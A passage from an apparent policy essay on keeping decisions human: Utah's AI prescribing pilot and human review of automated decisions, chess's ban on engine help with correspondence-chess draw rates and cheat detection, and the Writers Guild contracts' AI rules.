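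These stages require a company to show that its software performs well before the software can make the reserved decision without a supervisor, which is better than dropping the rule because a rival has done so. According to company figures reported by Deseret News (2026), clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the recommendations from Nolla's software, and Doctronic's had a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans. But agreement with doctors is a limited test, because the software and the doctor can make the same mistake. Reviewing only a sample also leaves out most disagreements. If doctors would disagree with 4% of 1,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample would include only about 4 of those 40.

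Small samples can also miss rare harms. If none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne cream, which seldom injures anyone, but not for a blood thinner. In Drug Topics (2026), the pharmacist Mohamed Jalloh opposed letting AI renew prescriptions, especially for mental health.

Utah's stated reason is access to care. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and a Doctronic renewal costs $4. Someone who can't afford a dermatologist, or would wait months for one, gains more from the pilot than from a guarantee that a person will decide. Utah may also want to attract companies, and being first helps with that. But nothing suggests it acted because another state was drawing companies away.

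California and Utah disagree less than they seem to. California's SB 1120 lets software approve care but reserves refusals for people, because an insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses care. A prescribing app has the opposite incentive, since a subscriber who is told that no treatment would help may cancel. California's reasoning would therefore call for the closest human review of the software's approvals in Utah, but Utah's pilot reduces that review as it grows.

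The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027, but federal law could end it sooner. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### What human review costs and how well it works

Direct evidence on the cost of these laws is scarce. Most studies of the GDPR measure the effects of the whole law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022), for example, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that half as many new apps entered it. Those apps were subject to rules on consent and data collection, but few were used to decide who got a loan, so their disappearance is weak evidence about Article 22. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, still makes automated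 credit decisions in seconds across Europe, so the law has not prevented fast lending.

Weak compliance can also keep costs low. A New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions, even if they don't.

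In hiring, human discretion can make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring*, by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. In lending, Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2024) found that small US banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their pandemic relief loans. Requiring a human step could bring back some of the bias that automation had reduced. But human underwriters coped better than software when the pandemic disrupted the car-loan market, so which does better depends partly on how unusual conditions are.

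A law that reserves only the final decision for people may disadvantage employers much less. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either an AI system or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers and were more likely to stay through their first month. The employer benefited from automating interviews while people still made the decision that a law would most likely reserve for them.

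Delay is a more serious problem in medicine. Under a rule like SB 1120, software can approve requests at once, but a patient whose request it can't approve has to wait for a clinician, even if the answer is yes. Suppose software approves 85% of requests immediately and the rest wait two days. If clinicians then approve a third of those, 5% of all patients wait two days for care that a less cautious program might have approved at once or might have refused. The rule helps these patients only if the insurer would otherwise have installed a program that refused them.

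All these benefits require a reviewer who is willing to disagree with the system. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured one race. When the bias was severe, participants followed the advice up to about 90% of the time. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. Drivers had used their data rights to challenge the company. According to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), a European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Omnibus would weaken those rights for workers.

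A regulator could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding refusals it knows to be wrong to their queue. If reviewers reversed 80 out of 100, human review would be worth a good deal of delay, but if they reversed only five, the company would be paying them to do little more than sign off.

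## Chess and screenwriting: limits kept by rules of play and union contract

Chess and Hollywood both limit the use of AI, though no government requires them to. The ban on computer help in chess is a rule of play, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and other organizers could change by a vote. Hollywood's limit on AI writing is part of a contract between a union and the studios. The chess ban has lasted about twenty years since machines became clearly better than people, while the Hollywood limit dates only from 2023.

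### Chess after the programs won

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov drew a match with another program in 2003, but in 2006 the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program that anyone could buy. The gap has grown since. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means that the stronger player should score about ten points for each one the weaker player scores. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first among humans in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. In February the testing group CCRL (2026) rated the program Stockfish 18 at 4103 on its list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

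The two rating lists use different scales, because programs and people hardly ever meet in rated games. But even with 500 points taken off Stockfish's rating, Carlsen could expect only about two draws and 98 losses in 100 games.

People still want to play chess, even though machines easily beat them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022, though many accounts are inactive. ChessBase's *World Seniors* reports that the 2025 World Senior Championships attracted a record 467 players from 67 countries. Prize money for the world title, however, rose only from about $2 million in 2000, when Kasparov played Kramnik, to $2.5 million in 2024, a fall of around 30% after inflation. The pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably explain much of the growth in playing, so it doesn't show that the ban attracted anyone.

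Chess spectators come to see which person will win, and they can watch Stockfish at home for free. A player who secretly copies Stockfish's moves therefore cheats them and gives them nothing new, whereas a lender that answers faster gives borrowers something they want. In the growth model, the customer premium for the limit on engine help is nearly the whole ticket price.

Organizers have also tried formats that allow computers. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult one, but the format never became popular. Programs also compete against each other in the Top Chess Engine Championship. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that its games start from risky, unbalanced positions because too many games would otherwise be drawn. Programs have made human chess easier to watch, as long as the players can't see the programs' estimates of who is ahead.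 Broadcasts show these estimates, so a beginner can see at once that a champion has blundered.

### Correspondence chess without the ban

In correspondence chess, players send each other moves by post or through a server and can take days over each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use chess programs, since nobody can check what a player does at home during a game that lasts two years. The Correspondence Chess League of America has counted the draws in the first 32 world championship finals, and ICCF reports cover the two since.

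| Final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 14th | 1994–1999 | 43.8% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 68.6% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 100% of the games finished by August 2026 |

Even these figures overstate how often anybody wins. In the 33rd final, all ten wins came against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other 16 players drew all 120 games among themselves, and the ten who had beaten Dronov now share the title. The previous champion, Jon Edwards, won two of his 16 games, one because his opponent made a clerical error and the other against a player who, The Spectator reports, seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another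 game and failed.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that he could once win by finding moves that the programs of the time missed. He thinks the main hope left for people is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. Each serious player now needs powerful hardware just to keep up, as in the race for speed in stock trading.

The ICCF has responded by trying to separate the players in other ways. Nickel (2025) says in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws, and describes a trial of a scoring system in which a player with more pieces left at the end of a drawn game can get 3 points to the opponent's 1. But the federation has not tried to bring back the ban. Its Rules Committee discussed a rated division without programs, but the idea did not win majority support, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules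 Director*. In 2025 the federation decided that every rated event must allow computers, according to the Czech correspondence association's *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (SKSCR, 2025).

Allowing programs has hurt the contest more than it has reduced the number of players. The 34th final started with 15 players because the organizers could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. Yet Tani (2026) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that entries for the championship's first stage rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. Some people evidently enjoy the research even if they seldom win, but Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, estimates that the federation's kind of chess appeals to "no more than a few thousand worldwide".

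Chess.com, which offers games at a similar pace but forbids players to use programs, had to cap entries to its 2023 championship for such games at 35,000. The organizers also differ in resources, and Lockwood complains that the commercial sites have software budgets thousands of times larger than the ICCF's. But the comparison shows that an organizer can keep the limit in remote play and attract far more people than one without it.

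Programs still influence over-the-board chess despite the ban, because players study with them and memorize their moves before a game. This has probably helped make elite players more accurate and so harder to beat. According to The Spectator, 75% of the games in the 1886 title match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. Organizers can settle a tied match with faster games, in which people make more mistakes, but correspondence players with good programs make few mistakes at any speed.

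### Catching cheats

A phone can now beat any grandmaster, so the ban on computer help works only if it is enforced. Organizers search players, forbid phones, and sometimes delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice can't send help in time. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in France, and FIDE banned him for six years.

Investigators also look for cheating in the moves themselves, with methods that owe much to the computer scientist Kenneth Regan:

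1. A program analyses the positions the player faced, leaving out memorized openings and positions where the result was already clear.
2. A statistical model predicts how often a person with that rating would choose the program's favourite move.
3. The investigator compares the prediction with what the player did.

Suppose the model predicts 110 matches in 200 moves, with a standard deviation of 7. A player who makes 138 matches is four standard deviations above the prediction. An honest player would score that high about once in 30,000 performances. If officials check 100,000 performances a year, about three honest players will reach that score by luck, so officials need other evidence too.

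The test can also miss a careful cheat. A grandmaster who takes five hints in those 200 moves adds at most five matches, which is less than one standard deviation, but five hints at the right moments could still win several games.

Nobody knows how common such cheating is. In 2022 Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players cheat, which could mean up to 140,000 accounts. The estimate appeared in a report that concluded Hans Niemann, an American grandmaster, had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Carlsen had just left a tournament after losing to Niemann over the board. FIDE later found no evidence that Niemann had cheated in over-the-board games, and fined Carlsen for withdrawing. Proven cases at the top of over-the-board chess are rare, but a ban that is hard to enforce leads honest players to suspect each other.

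### The 2023 writers' contract

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract that followed has four main rules on AI:

- **Authorship:** A program can't be a writer, and text it generates doesn't count as literary material under the contract.
- **Pay and credit:** If a studio gives a writer AI-generated text to work from, that text can't reduce the writer's pay or claim to credit.
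- **Disclosure:** A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated.
- **Choice:** Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

The rule on pay removes the most obvious way to save money with AI, because a studio that gives a writer an AI draft must pay as much as if the draft did not exist. If a first draft cost $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, for example, a studio without the rule could generate a poor draft in minutes, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save $60,000.

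The contract does not clearly forbid a studio from filming a script that no writer worked on. US copyright law discourages this because it does not protect text that a machine produced without a human author, so competitors could copy the script.

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for all the major studios, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon. If the rule costs Disney an extra $60,000 for a draft, it costs Netflix the same, as it would under a law. A studio that broke the contract would gain an advantage only until the guild found out and took it to arbitration. A studio that refused to sign would lose most experienced screenwriters, because the guild forbids its members to work for companies that haven't signed the contract.

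The studios also had a legal advantage over the AI companies, which have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can slow down together. US law already largely exempts terms that employers negotiate with a union in collective bargaining. The writers wanted the limit for their own sake, and bargaining for it gave the studios a lawful way to adopt it together.

Keeping the limit also costs the studios little. If the script accounts for 2% of a film's budget, a free script would save at most 2%, and a bad one could waste the other 98%. The studios accepted the AI rules only after a long strike, but those rules may have cost them less than the concessions on pay.

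### The 2026 contract

The next negotiation was much calmer. Ulaby (2026) reported on 6 April that the guild and the studios had reached a tentative agreement after less than a month of talks, a speed that Fortune (2026) called a stark contrast to 2023. According to the WGA's summary (2026), the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and runs until 1 May 2030. The WGA announced that members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456.

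The main addition on AI is that a studio licensing writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, but it can't veto the licence, and the studio doesn't have to agree to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI. The guild had put more effort into its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions. That may have been reasonable for a union whose members were short of work, but it leaves the AI rules largely as they were in 2023 for four years, during which the technology is likely to change a great deal.

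The guild doesn't appear to have announced that any studio has broken the AI rules. This is weak evidence that they all comply, because a producer can ask a chatbot for an outline, retype it and present it as their own. Writers can also use AI secretly, and a script can't be checked against a best answer the way a chess move can. The closest public dispute involved the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which filed a complaint in 2025 over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*.

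### Producers outside the contract

The contract doesn't bind foreign producers, or American ones who work without guild members. In 2024 the Swiss director Peter Luisi made *The Last Screenwriter* from a script credited to ChatGPT. A London cinema cancelled the premiere after about 200 complaints from people who had not yet seen the film, and it went online for free. The complaints show that some people object strongly to AI writing.

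Short dramas for phones, with episodes of a minute or two, are a more serious rival. By industry estimates, they earned about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in China in 2024, more than the country's cinemas took. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that short-drama apps outside China earned nearly $700 million in the first quarter of 2025. Most of this money went to shows with human actors and writers, so it measures demand for cheap drama, not for AI-made drama. But the audience for short dramas is used to simple plots and low production values, which AI video can imitate more easily than those of a feature film.

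AI video threatens the limit more than AI writing does because it can replace sets, cameras and crews, which cost far more than scripts. A film made for a twentieth of the usual budget needs only a twentieth of the usual revenue to break even. A producer outside the contract could pay a human writer the full guild rate and still keep most of the savings.

Studios can use AI video too, since the writers' contract doesn't cover visual effects. Netflix used generative AI to show a building collapsing in its Argentine series *El Eternauta* and said in 2025 that this was ten times faster than the usual methods. If the studios fail to match outsiders' costs, they could lose their audience even if they obey every rule on writing. The guild describes an "industry contraction" that has reduced the number of jobs, but the contraction began when streaming companies cut spending on new shows, so it isn't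 good evidence that AI has displaced anyone.

### What people pay for human work

Chess spectators care who chose the moves, but film audiences may not know or care who wrote the dialogue. Several experiments have tested how much a human author matters. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) randomly labeled AI-generated pictures as made by a person or by AI, and people rated the same pictures as more beautiful, profound and worth more when the label credited a person. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found that ordinary readers could not reliably tell AI poems from those of famous poets, and tended to rate the AI poems higher.

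Giving these opinions required no sacrifice. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) tested what people would give up. They gave several hundred people the first part of a story by ChatGPT and told half of them that a human had written it. Those who knew that AI had written it judged it more predictable and less authentic, but gave up as much money or time as the others to read the ending. Afterwards, about 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. People may therefore overstate how much they care whether a human wrote a story, although curiosity about the ending may also have outweighed any dislike of AI authorship. Someone choosing between two films at a cinema would not yet be curious about how either one ends.

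Even a modest preference for human writing could protect the limit if audiences knew which scripts were AI-written. Suppose 40% of viewers would pay a quarter less for a film with an AI-written script. Revenue would fall by 10%, far more than the 2% of the budget that the studio saved on the script. If viewers don't know, the studio keeps the saving without losing revenue. The writers' contract requires studios to disclose AI-generated material to writers but not to audiences, so viewers who would reward human writing often can't recognize it.
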